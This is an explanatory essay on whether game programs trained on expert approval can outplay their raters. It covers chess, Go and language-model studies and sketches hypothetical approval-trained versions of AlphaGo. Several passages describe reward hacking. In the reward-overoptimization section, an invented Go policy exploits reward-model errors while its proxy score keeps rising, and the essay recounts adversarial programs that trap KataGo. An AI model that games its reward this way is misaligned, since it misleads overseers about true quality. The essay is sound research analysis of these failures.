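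In 2019 Isaac Kamlish, Isaac Bentata Chocron and Nicholas McCarthy presented SentiMATE, a chess program trained on what commentators write. One network found comments about the quality of a move, and another decided whether each comment was favourable. A third network learned to evaluate moves from those judgements. When every program looked only one move ahead, SentiMATE beat a random player and the team's version of DeepChess, a network that learns from which side won.

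This win is little evidence that training on approval works better than training on outcomes, because both programs were weak. A player who looks only one move ahead misses simple tactics, so beating one doesn't show much about how a program would do in master-level chess. Many commentators also write after a game is over, so their praise partly reflects the outcome.

### Deep Blue and the value of search

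None of these programs searched deeply. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second. It usually looked about twelve half-moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and much further when the moves were forced. Its evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line.

Deep Blue's developers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, set most of the weights in its evaluation function by hand. The function combined about 8,000 features, according to their paper *Deep Blue* (2002). Grandmasters, including Joel Benjamin, played against the machine and pointed out what it misjudged. The developers automated only a little of the tuning. For some of the king-safety weights, they used Tesauro's comparison training on grandmaster games, which taught the function to rank the grandmaster's move above the alternatives.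 The same group had fitted the weights of an earlier machine, Deep Thought, to the moves of 900 master games.

Neither procedure depended on who won. A loss in a practice game could prompt the team to change Deep Blue, but a person decided what to change. The search also used facts that didn't depend on opinion, such as checkmates, draws and tables of solved endgames. Apart from these, Deep Blue chose its moves using human judgement of positions, and it beat the best human player.

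Search can lead a program to play a good move that its human judge would reject. Suppose the judge knows only how to count material, with a pawn worth one, a knight three and a queen nine. She disapproves of a move that gives up a knight, because it leaves her side three points down. But if every reply allows a sequence that wins the queen, she will approve of the position at the end of it, where her side is six points up. A program that searches to the end of the sequence and uses her scores there will play the sacrifice.

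A program that combines human judgement of positions with enough search can therefore play better than its raters. Their skill is more likely to limit a program that plays whichever move they like best on sight. Even deep search cannot correct misjudgements of advantages that appear only beyond the moves it examines, and the value of move 37 depended on the next 50 to 100 moves.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue turned down a chance to win pawns and instead shut down Kasparov's counterplay. The move seemed so human to Kasparov that he suspected a grandmaster had intervened. Deep Blue found the move, which experts admired, by calculating more than any of them could.

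Six games are too few to prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but later programs clearly surpassed the best humans. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. By 2018 Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, was far stronger than any human and only about 50 Elo points behind AlphaZero.

That small gap is not a fair measure of what human judgement plus search can achieve, because game results had shaped Stockfish too. Since 2013, volunteers have lent computer time to test each proposed change by playing thousands of games between the current version and the changed one. The developers generally keep a change only if it passes these tests. Other programmers fit the weights to results directly. In Peter Österlund's method, which he introduced with his program Texel in 2014, a computer adjusts the weights until the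 scores of positions predict who won as accurately as possible. People still proposed the features in these engines, but they used game results to choose which ones to keep and how much weight to give them. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation in 2024.

Deep Blue is thus a purer example than the engines that followed it, though it played less well. Its method also failed in Go. In 1998, the year after Kasparov's defeat, strong players could still beat the best Go programs after giving them 25 to 30 extra stones. Go has far more legal moves to search than chess, and nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. Professionals can still say which of two positions they prefer, and a modern network can learn from those choices without explanations. Programmers in 1998 had no workable way to do this for Go.

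The table sets the programs side by side. "Outcome training" includes training on a game's own score.

| Program | Who judged | What they judged | Search | Against its judges | Against outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon network, 1987 | Tesauro | Moves, from −100 to +100 | None | Expected to win 35–40% | No direct match |
| Comparison network, 1988 | Tesauro | His move against each alternative | None | Won 42% | A later board-only version lost 45–55 |
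| Neurogammon, 1989 | Tesauro | Moves in expert games | None | No published match | Won just over 40% with the same features |
| TAMER, Tetris | Nine trainers | Each placement | One placement | Unknown | 66 lines, against up to 586,103 |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | Nine trainers | The last few seconds of play | None | Six programs won, three drew level | Much better |
| Atari, 2017 | Contractors | Pairs of short clips | None | Not tested | Better in Enduro, worse in several games |
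| Chess annotations, 2015 | Annotators | Moves and positions | Yes | Not tested | Not tested; slightly weaker than hand-tuned weights |
| SentiMATE, 2019 | Commentators | Moves, in words | One move | Not tested | Beat a version of DeepChess at the same depth |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Its developers and grandmasters | Features of positions | Very deep | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | No comparable program existed |
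| Stockfish, 2018 | Its developers, with test games deciding | Features of positions | Very deep | Far stronger than any human | Scored 43% against AlphaZero |

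## Experiments with programs in the place of raters

Human judgements are expensive, and researchers cannot easily vary how well a rater plays. An engine with a fixed thinking time has a measurable strength and can score billions of moves. Several teams have therefore trained student programs on the output of engines or weaker models, or on the recorded games of players with known ratings. Some of these teachers provide examples to copy, and others judge how good a move is. Only the judgements count as approval, but studies that use examples test a closely related question, whether a student can outplay its teacher.

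### Copying human players

AlphaGo's two policies allow a fairly clean comparison between copying people and learning from results, because the self-play policy started as a copy of the imitative one. The extra training therefore accounts for its lead of at least 240 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero also soon overtook a network with the same architecture that had learned from human games. As in Tesauro's backgammon experiments, the network that predicted human moves better played worse.

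Nobody judged moves in either experiment. The results show that outcome training can improve on imitation, but not that an imitator is limited to its teachers' level, because DeepMind tested the imitators against other programs rather than against the people they had copied.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared chess networks with the players they imitated. The team took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three networks on games between players rated below 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish so the team could estimate its rating.

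The results depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a network plays its less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a human would, while near zero it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, well above any player whose games they were trained on, but the network capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

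The team also proved that, under simplified conditions, an imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. It in effect picks a teacher at random for each move and copies that teacher's choice. If three players' choices in a position win 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the imitator averages 50%, which is below the best player's 60%. At a temperature near zero, it plays the most common choice, as if the players had voted, so their individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

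For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average. But much of that gain came from a small share of positions, where the improvement was much larger. Weak players often play reasonably for a while and then blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the sound move can still be the most popular.

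This works only if the players' errors differ. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, and suggest that this is why the third network did not outperform the players it learned from. They think a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a network of this size, playing from text alone, reaches a rating of about 1,500 regardless of which players it learns from.

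Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. A low temperature removes rare good moves as well as rare blunders. AlphaGo's imitative network already gave move 37 a very low prior, and lowering the temperature would have reduced the chance of playing it to practically zero.

### Students that know more than their teachers

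OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used weaker models as teachers. In its chess experiments, the team trained a small language model on the correct answers to some puzzles, then had it choose moves in new ones. They trained a larger model to give the same answers, mistakes included. The small model's moves were examples, not ratings. For comparison, the team also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They measured the result as

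share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher solves 40% of the puzzles, the ceiling is 80% and the student solves 50%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Students usually outperformed their teachers. In chess, the share recovered could exceed 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. The team got better results by adding two intermediate models between the small model and the largest, with each model teaching the next larger one. In Go, the equivalent would be to train a program on professionals' approval and then use that program as the rater for the next one.

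A student can beat its teacher here because it starts with knowledge of its own. The models came from the GPT-4 family and had learned from a vast amount of text, so a few imperfect answers could draw out chess ability they already had. A Go network that starts from random settings has no such ability at first. AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games, but those games came from the same community as its possible raters.

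The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. The OpenAI team points out that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should learn to reproduce its teacher exactly, and the share recovered would be zero. Their other experiments suggest that mistakes do less harm when they are hard to imitate, which agrees with the results from Lichess games. A student can average out haphazard errors, but it will learn a consistent one such as the rule against fifth-line shoulder hits, which was also easy to learn.

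One part of the OpenAI study did use judgements, though not in a game. A small model judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and a larger model learned from its judgements. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is closer to approval training than the chess puzzles are, and the results were worse. But the team trained only reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

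### A judge that scores every move

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained chess networks on judgements from a much stronger teacher, Stockfish. It spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, estimating the player's chance of winning after each one. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A person judging moves nonstop for that long would get through only about 190 million.

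The student learned to predict Stockfish's score for a move. During a game it scored every legal move and played the highest-scoring one, without looking ahead. It was therefore a reward model that chose moves directly, much like TAMER in Tetris.

In a tournament among programs, the largest student rated 2,299 and its teacher, Stockfish, 2,711. With that 412-point gap, the student would score about 9% against Stockfish at that setting. The student solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, and the teacher solved 99.8%. In fast games against people on Lichess, the student reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Training on approval of single moves can therefore produce very strong play, at least with billions of judgements from a judge much stronger than any human.

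Larger students did better, with diminishing returns. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million adjustable weights added 234 points, and then doubling its size added 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues did not know whether even larger networks would catch up with Stockfish.

They also compared training on Stockfish's judgements with training on its example moves. A small student trained on Stockfish's scores solved 83% of puzzles, while one trained to copy its preferred move solved 66%. But scoring every legal move gave the first student about 29 times as much data from the same positions. When the team trained students on equal amounts of data, they found that the extra data explained most of the advantage. Human raters could not easily supply that much data, particularly in Go, which has many more legal moves than chess.

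Scoring moves one at a time also led the student to draw some games it should have won. The training data counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the student could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. A reward based on the game's result would have penalised these draws. The team dealt with the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the student's top five moves all scored above 99%.

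### How much of the gap is search

The teacher could look ahead and the student could not, so the student's 412-point deficit may not be evidence for a rater ceiling. The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Both programs were trained by self-play, and both played with and without search.

| Program | Learned from | Without search | With search |
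|---|---|---|---|
| Largest student | Stockfish's scores | 2,299 | Not tested |
| AlphaZero, using its value estimates | Self-play | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, using its value estimates | Self-play | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, the student's teacher | – | – | 2,711 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, slightly more than the gap between the student's rating and its teacher's. The same gain would raise the student to about 2,740 to 2,780, and it could then pass Stockfish at the 50-millisecond setting. This is a guess, because Ruoss and colleagues never added search to the student. They also warn against close comparisons between programs that differ in their inputs and training.

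The network's design also explains some of the deficit, since a student can fall short of its judge simply by not learning everything the judge could teach. Leela's network was stronger than the student even without search. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a later design, adapted to chess, that Ruoss and colleagues say outplays their own networks of similar size with less computation.

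According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's evaluation network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human-written rules. Combined with search, the network made the engine stronger than that earlier version. The developers relied on test games to decide whether to keep it, as they did with other changes.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that KataGo's policy alone picked the same move as KataGo's search in 74% of middle-game Go positions. Strong amateurs had played the search's move 39.5% of the time. Search thus changed the policy's choice in about a quarter of positions, even though the policy had already learned from earlier searches. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from the moves its search chose, and the search improved as the network did.

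### Language models with an engine as judge

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to play chess or Go with an engine scoring their moves. The model reads a position, writes some reasoning and proposes a move, and the engine's score becomes its reward. This is closer to the usual form of approval training than searchless chess is, because the engine scores the model's own proposals.

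In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with between 3 and 8 billion weights on chess puzzles. In one version of the experiment, the reward was the chance of winning after the model's move, as estimated by the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues. In the other, the model received 1 for the puzzle's correct move and 0 for any other. Neither reward depended on the result of a game. The network's estimates generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful from the all-or-nothing reward.

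All the models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while their judge solved 95.4%. Hwang and colleagues blamed the plateau on the models' poor grasp of chess. Before this training, none of the models could correctly write down a position after one to five further moves. Even the versions tuned to follow instructions did little better than chance at picking the better of two moves. Giving two of the models 1,000 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3 beforehand did not raise the plateau. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar plateau in move quality, although training reduced illegal moves and false claims of checkmate.

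These plateaus provide little evidence about the rater ceiling, because a student that solves 30% of the puzzles when its judge solves 95% is far below the limit of what the judge can recognise.

Part of the problem was that the models kept proposing the same few moves. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a list of allowed moves and, if it missed the best one, removed the moves it had tried and asked again. With this change, a model with 3 billion weights solved more puzzles than one with 7 billion trained in the ordinary way. The judge was the same, so the improvement came from showing it more moves. Move 37 had a very low prior, so a program would need a similar change to propose it to a rater.

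In the *VAM* experiments, models trained on a fixed set of positions solved more puzzles, while those trained on positions from their own games against an engine played better in full games. A similar mismatch between training and play may have held back Tesauro's preference networks.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, addressed the lack of chess knowledge by first training a 7-billion-parameter model on an engine's best moves and continuations. They then rewarded the model according to how the engine ranked its moves. It beat a much larger open model from OpenAI on several chess tests. However, models trained on single best moves often gave reasoning that did not match the move they chose, while those trained on sequences of moves were more consistent. A misleading explanation does not affect an engine that scores only the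 move, but a human rater might rely on it.

### LoGos and its limits

The strongest result in Go comes from LoGos, a language model that Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. They first trained it on about 10 million positions with the Go program KataGo's suggested moves, likely continuations and estimates of who was winning, along with worked reasoning from mathematics and programming. LoGos then proposed its own moves and earned up to 1 point for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten and 0.1 for other moves. It lost part of the reward if it misjudged its chance of winning.

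Training on the examples alone brought the model to between 60% and 70% on a test of 1,000 positions, and further training on KataGo's scores raised the larger version to 88.6%. A network that imitates players of the highest amateur and professional rank scored 87.8%. Models that skipped the examples never reached the 67.4% scored by a network that imitates beginners. Rewarding only KataGo's first choice also gave worse results than using the graded scores.

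Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a level comparable to professionals. But the test is lenient, because it accepts any of KataGo's candidate moves, and even the imitation beginner passes two-thirds of it. With 1,000 positions, a lead of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. LoGos is clearly much better than other language models of its size, but the test does not show that it plays nearly as well as KataGo.

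LoGos, too, has trouble keeping track of the board. It originally read a game as a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as the list grew longer. When the team added a grid showing where the stones were, LoGos stayed accurate beyond 200 moves. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes similar trouble in OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained using a grader that compared its answers with KataGo's analysis. The model did well on nearly empty boards, but with 100 or more stones it mostly earned little beyond the credit for correct formatting.

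Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested a version of LoGos on *atari*, a threat to capture a group on the next move. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the placement of one stone, so that the same move made the threat in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs. Where the threat was absent, KataGo estimated an average 4.6% chance of winning after the move and 48.6% after an alternative. The model seldom clearly preferred either move, but when it did, it chose the better one only 19.5% of the time. The team had trained LoGos further on Go terms and commentary, which may have affected its play. Even so, its original judge would have caught these errors easily, unlike the errors at issue with move 37.

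None of these teams trained a language model only on wins and losses. *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), on a program that plays five in a row, explains that language models take so long to finish a game that the developers rewarded each turn based on an estimated chance of winning instead of waiting for the result. These experiments therefore include no equivalent of Tesauro's comparison of preferences with results in backgammon. A language model trained on wins would also have to learn to keep track of the board before it could discover a move that its judges had missed.

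## An approval-trained AlphaGo, part by part

Expert approval could have replaced the win signal at three points in the 2016 AlphaGo. Experts could have rated its moves, rated the positions its search reached, or supplied the reward for its self-play. AlphaGo's published search rule is enough to calculate some of what the resulting programs would have done. Any estimate of their strength is conjecture, because nobody appears to have built them.

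### How the search reached move 37

In each simulation, AlphaGo walked down the tree of possible moves, and at every position it took the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found so far through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c scales the second term, the bonus that makes the program explore.

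Google put the probability of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, so this estimate uses P = 0.0001. It also uses c = 5, which Silver and colleagues list for the match against Fan Hui, and assumes the best rival move has a value of 0.1, or a 55% chance of winning. A move without visits has a starting value of 0, so move 37's score is only its bonus, 0.0005 × √N. This score reaches 0.1 after 40,000 simulations, when √N is 200. The rival also has a small bonus, so if its prior is 0.5, move 37 gets its first visit after about 50,000 simulations.

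The first visit to move 37 halves its bonus and the second cuts it to a third of its original size, so from then on the search's choice depends on the value. The table assumes that every visit to the move returns the same value.

| Value of move 37 (rival: 0.1) | Chance of winning | Visits in the first million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | About 950,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | About 200 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | About 10 |
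| −0.1 | 45% | 2 |

Even if move 37 is exactly as good as its rival, it gets only about 200 visits, because the search divides visits between equal moves in proportion to their priors. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so move 37 had to look clearly better than the alternatives. At a value of 0.2, it would have overtaken the rival after roughly 100,000 simulations. If the most-visited and highest-valued moves differed when time ran out, AlphaGo searched longer, which helped moves it discovered late.

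AlphaGo probably had enough time. The fast playouts ran at about 1,000 a second per processor thread on an empty board. At that rate, the single-machine version, with 48 processors, needed about a second for 50,000 playouts. The version with 1,202 processors could do many more. AlphaGo also kept searching during the opponent's turn and reused the relevant part of the tree.

These numbers are illustrative, because the constants come from the Fan Hui match and the version that played Lee Sedol may have used others. Silver and colleagues also list a "softmax temperature" of 0.67, which adjusts the policy's probabilities before the search uses them. By the usual convention, a temperature below 1 makes small probabilities smaller. If the 1 in 10,000 was the probability before this adjustment, the prior in the search was a few in a million, and the search would have needed tens of millions of simulations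 to reach the move. If the team used the opposite convention, the prior was nearer 1 in 1,000, and about a thousand simulations were enough. Under either convention, a low prior delays the first visit, and the search then keeps returning to the move only if its value is high.

In AlphaGo, half of that value came from the value network and half from the playouts, and both depended on who won.

### Design A: experts rate the moves

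In the simplest design, experts score candidate moves, a network learns to predict the scores, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction, without searching. The program would play move 37, the shoulder hit, only if the network scored it above the other 324 empty points. If the raters preferred a conventional move and the network had learned their preferences, the program would play that move, although a prediction error could still give the shoulder hit the highest score.

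The strength of such a program is harder to predict, but Silver and colleagues' ratings give some idea. The imitative policy alone rated 1,517, and the self-play policy's lead over it implies a rating of about 1,760 or somewhat higher. Fan Hui, a professional, rated 2,908 on the same scale. So even after training on the results of 1.28 million games, a network of that size playing without search was around 1,100 points weaker than he was.

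Training on approval might have improved the network more than self-play did, since a rater can object to one bad move without condemning the whole game. Small improvements in a network's choices also mattered a lot. Enlarging the imitative network raised its accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.4% to 55.9%, yet the larger network beat the smaller one in 67% of their games. But to match Fan Hui, the program would have needed to gain about 1,400 rating points over the imitative network.

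A range of 1,500 to 1,800 seems reasonable for a 2016 network.

Such a program would have been weaker than its professional raters because it could not read out fights, regardless of how they rated shoulder hits. Without search, larger networks play much better than smaller ones, as the chess network trained on Stockfish's scores showed, but that network learned from far more judgements than people could supply.

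### Design B: experts compare positions, and the program searches

Design B keeps AlphaGo's search and its human-trained priors but replaces the value network. The new network learns to score positions from experts' comparisons, as in Karpathy's thought experiment.

The scores must be converted before the search can use them, because they have no fixed zero and the search rule gives an unvisited move a value of 0. If every familiar position scored well above 0, unvisited moves would look much worse, and the search would rarely try moves without high priors. The designers could score each position for both players, take the difference and compress it into the range from −1 to 1.

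Now suppose the raters dislike the position after move 37, so the network gives it −0.1, while the best rival still has 0.1. The first visit comes at the same point as before, after 40,000 to 50,000 simulations, because the program has not yet evaluated the move. The second visit requires

0.0005 × √N / 2 > 0.2,

which takes 640,000 simulations. The third takes 1.44 million. The program plays the rival.

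The raters might well like Black's position twenty moves later, which could correct move 37's low initial value, but the search would not get that far. AlphaGo added the position after a move to its tree only once the move had more than about 40 visits, a threshold it adjusted as it ran. At a value of −0.1, move 37 would need some 256 million simulations to get 40 visits. At 0.05, only slightly below the rival move's value, it would still need 16 million.

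The designers could force the search to give each of the 325 legal moves at least 1,000 visits. This would take 325,000 simulations, which is feasible. The search would then reach some of the positions that follow move 37, but the program would still evaluate them according to the raters' preferences.

### When finished games would correct the raters

A search can completely override its raters' judgments only where it reaches positions where the rules determine the result. In chess, tactical sequences often lead to such positions. Suppose a player can force checkmate in five moves and the opponent has only one legal reply each time. With 35 options for each of the attacker's moves, there are at most 35⁵, or about 53 million, lines to check. Deep Blue could examine that many positions in about half a second. Once the program finds the checkmate, a rater's dislike of the sacrifice that began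 it no longer matters.

A Go opening offers no such proof. By Hassabis's account, move 37 took a hundred moves to pay off. Even with only three sensible moves a turn, that would make about 5 × 10⁴⁷ lines to check.

Search would correct the raters' mistakes more easily in fights and late in the game than in the opening. A fight over whether a group lives can end within a dozen moves, and experts rarely disagree about a group once it has been captured. Late in the game, the search can reach the final score. Opening advantages take longest to turn into territory or captures, so the raters' mistakes about them would last longest.

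AlphaGo's fast playouts complicate this, since they did reach the end of the game. If Design B keeps them, the rules still supply half of each value during play, even though no network has trained on results. With an approval score of −0.1, the playouts would have to average more than 0.3, a 65% win rate, to lift move 37 above its rival:

0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1.

With an approval score of 0.05, a win rate above 57.5% would be enough. But both sides play crudely in the playouts, and Silver and colleagues note that such evaluations are often inaccurate. Many thousands of playouts average out luck but not the playout policy's habitual mistakes, so a row of stones facing the centre might do better or worse than it should.

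The playouts nevertheless made AlphaGo much stronger. Silver and colleagues tested the program with different parts removed:

| Parts in use, on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitative policy, no search | 1,517 |
| Imitative policy, search and value network | 2,177 |
| Imitative policy, search and playouts | 2,416 |
| All of these | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui, for comparison | 2,908 |

The version rated 2,416 used no network trained on results. It learned from human moves and scored each playout by the rules of Go. If an approval network helped this version at all, Design B with playouts would rate above 2,416. If the network helped as much as AlphaGo's own value network did, the rating would be about 2,890. Running on many machines added another 250 points to the full program. An approval-trained AlphaGo could therefore plausibly have matched Fan Hui, if playouts count as a legitimate part of it.

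Without playouts, a rating of 2,177 is a better guide. A network trained on 100,000 comparisons would probably do worse than AlphaGo's value network, which was trained on over 30 million positions. But those positions came from games that the self-play policy finished without search, and professionals' judgments of some positions may be more accurate than the results of those games. A rating between 1,900 and 2,200 seems likely.

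Neither version of Design B could easily have become the program that beat Lee. As AlphaGo's play improved, its value network had better games to learn from. Stronger play in Design B would produce new positions, but the raters would judge them no better than before. The policy could still learn to copy the search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and the program would get better at reaching positions its raters like.

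### Design C: training the policy against a reward model

In Design C, the policy plays against itself and learns to reach positions that a reward model scores highly. It does not search during play. This design is closest to the program in Karpathy's *RLHF is just barely RL*.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in language models. Because human judgements were too expensive, they replaced the human rater with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against these smaller models and recorded how the true score changed.

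They measured how far the language model had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over what the new policy produces. In Go, a policy that always plays a move to which the old policy gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2, in that position. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality under reinforcement learning followed

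R(d) = d (a − b log d).

They also tried generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, for which the formula was

R(d) = d (a − b d).

Here a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. Quality starts at zero in both formulas.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are values chosen for illustration, in the formula for reinforcement learning:

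| d | Divergence (d²) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), about 4.5 here, and returns to its starting level at e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times that distance whatever the values of a and b. The reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress in every row.

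The formulas describe experiments with chatbots, and the one for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point. But Gao and colleagues used results up to n = 1,000 to choose the formula for picking the best of n answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall in true quality. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is real. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline requires another kind of error, such as scores that become less reliable as answers become less familiar.

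### How the program could end up weaker than its raters

Suppose professionals tend to prefer positions with walls of strong stones facing the centre. The comparisons use positions from human games, in which players who build such walls also keep their groups alive, so the reward model could learn that walls are good without learning that a wall around dead stones is worthless. A policy trained hard against this reward model might then build enormous walls and let its groups die. Its self-play opponent would not exploit this, because it trains on the same reward model, which gives it nothing for capturing those groups.

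Any professional would reject such a position at a glance, so the program would be playing badly by the raters' own standards. This failure is different from the rater ceiling, which is the limit set by how well the raters understand the game. Better raters would raise that ceiling but do little to correct a network that mispredicts their ratings. Correcting it requires ratings of the positions it gets wrong.

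This example is invented, but strong Go networks do have such weaknesses. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* documents programs trained to beat KataGo. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% by move 9. Its opponent had played poor moves from the start, but then set a trap that an expert amateur on the research team said a human would easily see, and KataGo fell into it. This version of KataGo had already been modified to resist an earlier trick involving passes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024), a study of the program's mistakes, notes that such opponents won more than 99% of their games when KataGo played without search.

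KataGo learned from game results, so its mistakes show that outcome rewards do not rule out large errors in unfamiliar positions. But when a program reaches such positions during outcome training, it loses games, and the losses correct its estimates. In Design C, the reward model's approval is the only measure of success, so training pushes the policy toward moves that the reward model wrongly approves.

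The policy in Design C also starts far below its professional raters, at about 1,517 Elo if it begins as AlphaGo's imitative network. It could finish weaker than them because it stopped improving too early or because it got worse after peaking. If training continued long enough, it could finish below 1,517.

### Limits and remedies

The obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak, which requires some measure of true quality, such as new expert judgements of the program's play. Test games would also work, but using wins to decide when to stop would bring game outcomes back into training. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from that policy, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

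The penalty particularly disadvantages moves with very low priors, such as move 37. With a penalty of strength β, move 37 becomes as likely as a rival with a prior of 0.5 only if its reward is higher by β × ln 5,000, or about 8.5β. If β is 0.1 and rewards range from −1 to 1, the required lead is 0.85. In the earlier example of AlphaGo's search, a lead of 0.1 was enough because the prior's influence faded as simulations accumulated. With the penalty, the prior's influence does not fade, however good the raters are.

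Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well.

More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a program can safely move from its starting policy for a given amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

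√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Beyond K of about log M, further optimisation risks chasing the reward model's errors. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely.

For Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons, log M is 11.5. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the gain by only 3%, and doubling the gain would take 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, comparisons. These figures are only a rough guide for Go, because the theory treats the quality of each possible answer as independent of the others, whereas a Go network can learn from one position about many similar ones. The experiments also could not always distinguish growth with the square root of log M from growth with log M, though they clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M.

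Aouad and colleagues also mention training several reward models and scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, two remedies from earlier work. Suppose five models score move 37 at 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and all give a conventional move 0.1. The average for move 37 is 0.14, so a program that uses averages plays it. A program that uses the lowest score gives it −0.3 and plays the conventional move. Pessimism would protect the program from worthless walls, but it would also make the program miss good moves that are merely unfamiliar.

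Fresh ratings look more promising for Go. After each round of training, experts would judge positions from the program's latest games, as the human raters did in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. They would mark down the walls around dead groups, and the reward model would learn from their ratings. Karpathy objects that a network corrected this way will have other flaws for the program to find. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives his objection some support. It describes an unforeseen weakness in KataGo besides the best-known one, though the attack that exploits it fails when KataGo searches for longer. Aouad and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance and left fresh ones to future work, so their formula does not cover how much fresh ratings would help.

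If fresh ratings did remove the worst errors, Design C would learn to play the moves its raters actually prefer. The rater ceiling would then limit it, because more ratings can't correct a mistaken belief that the raters share.

### Ranking the designs, and how to test the ranking

The ratings in the table are conjecture, based on the hardware and network sizes of AlphaGo's single-machine version in 2015.

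| Design | Likely Elo | Would it play move 37? |
|---|---|---|
| B, with playouts | 2,400–2,900 | Only if the playouts strongly favoured it |
| B, without playouts | 1,900–2,200 | Only if raters clearly preferred the resulting position |
| A | 1,500–1,800 | Almost certainly not |
| C, stopped early, with fresh ratings | 1,500–1,800 | Probably not |
| C, trained hard on fixed ratings | Below 1,500 | Perhaps, by accident |

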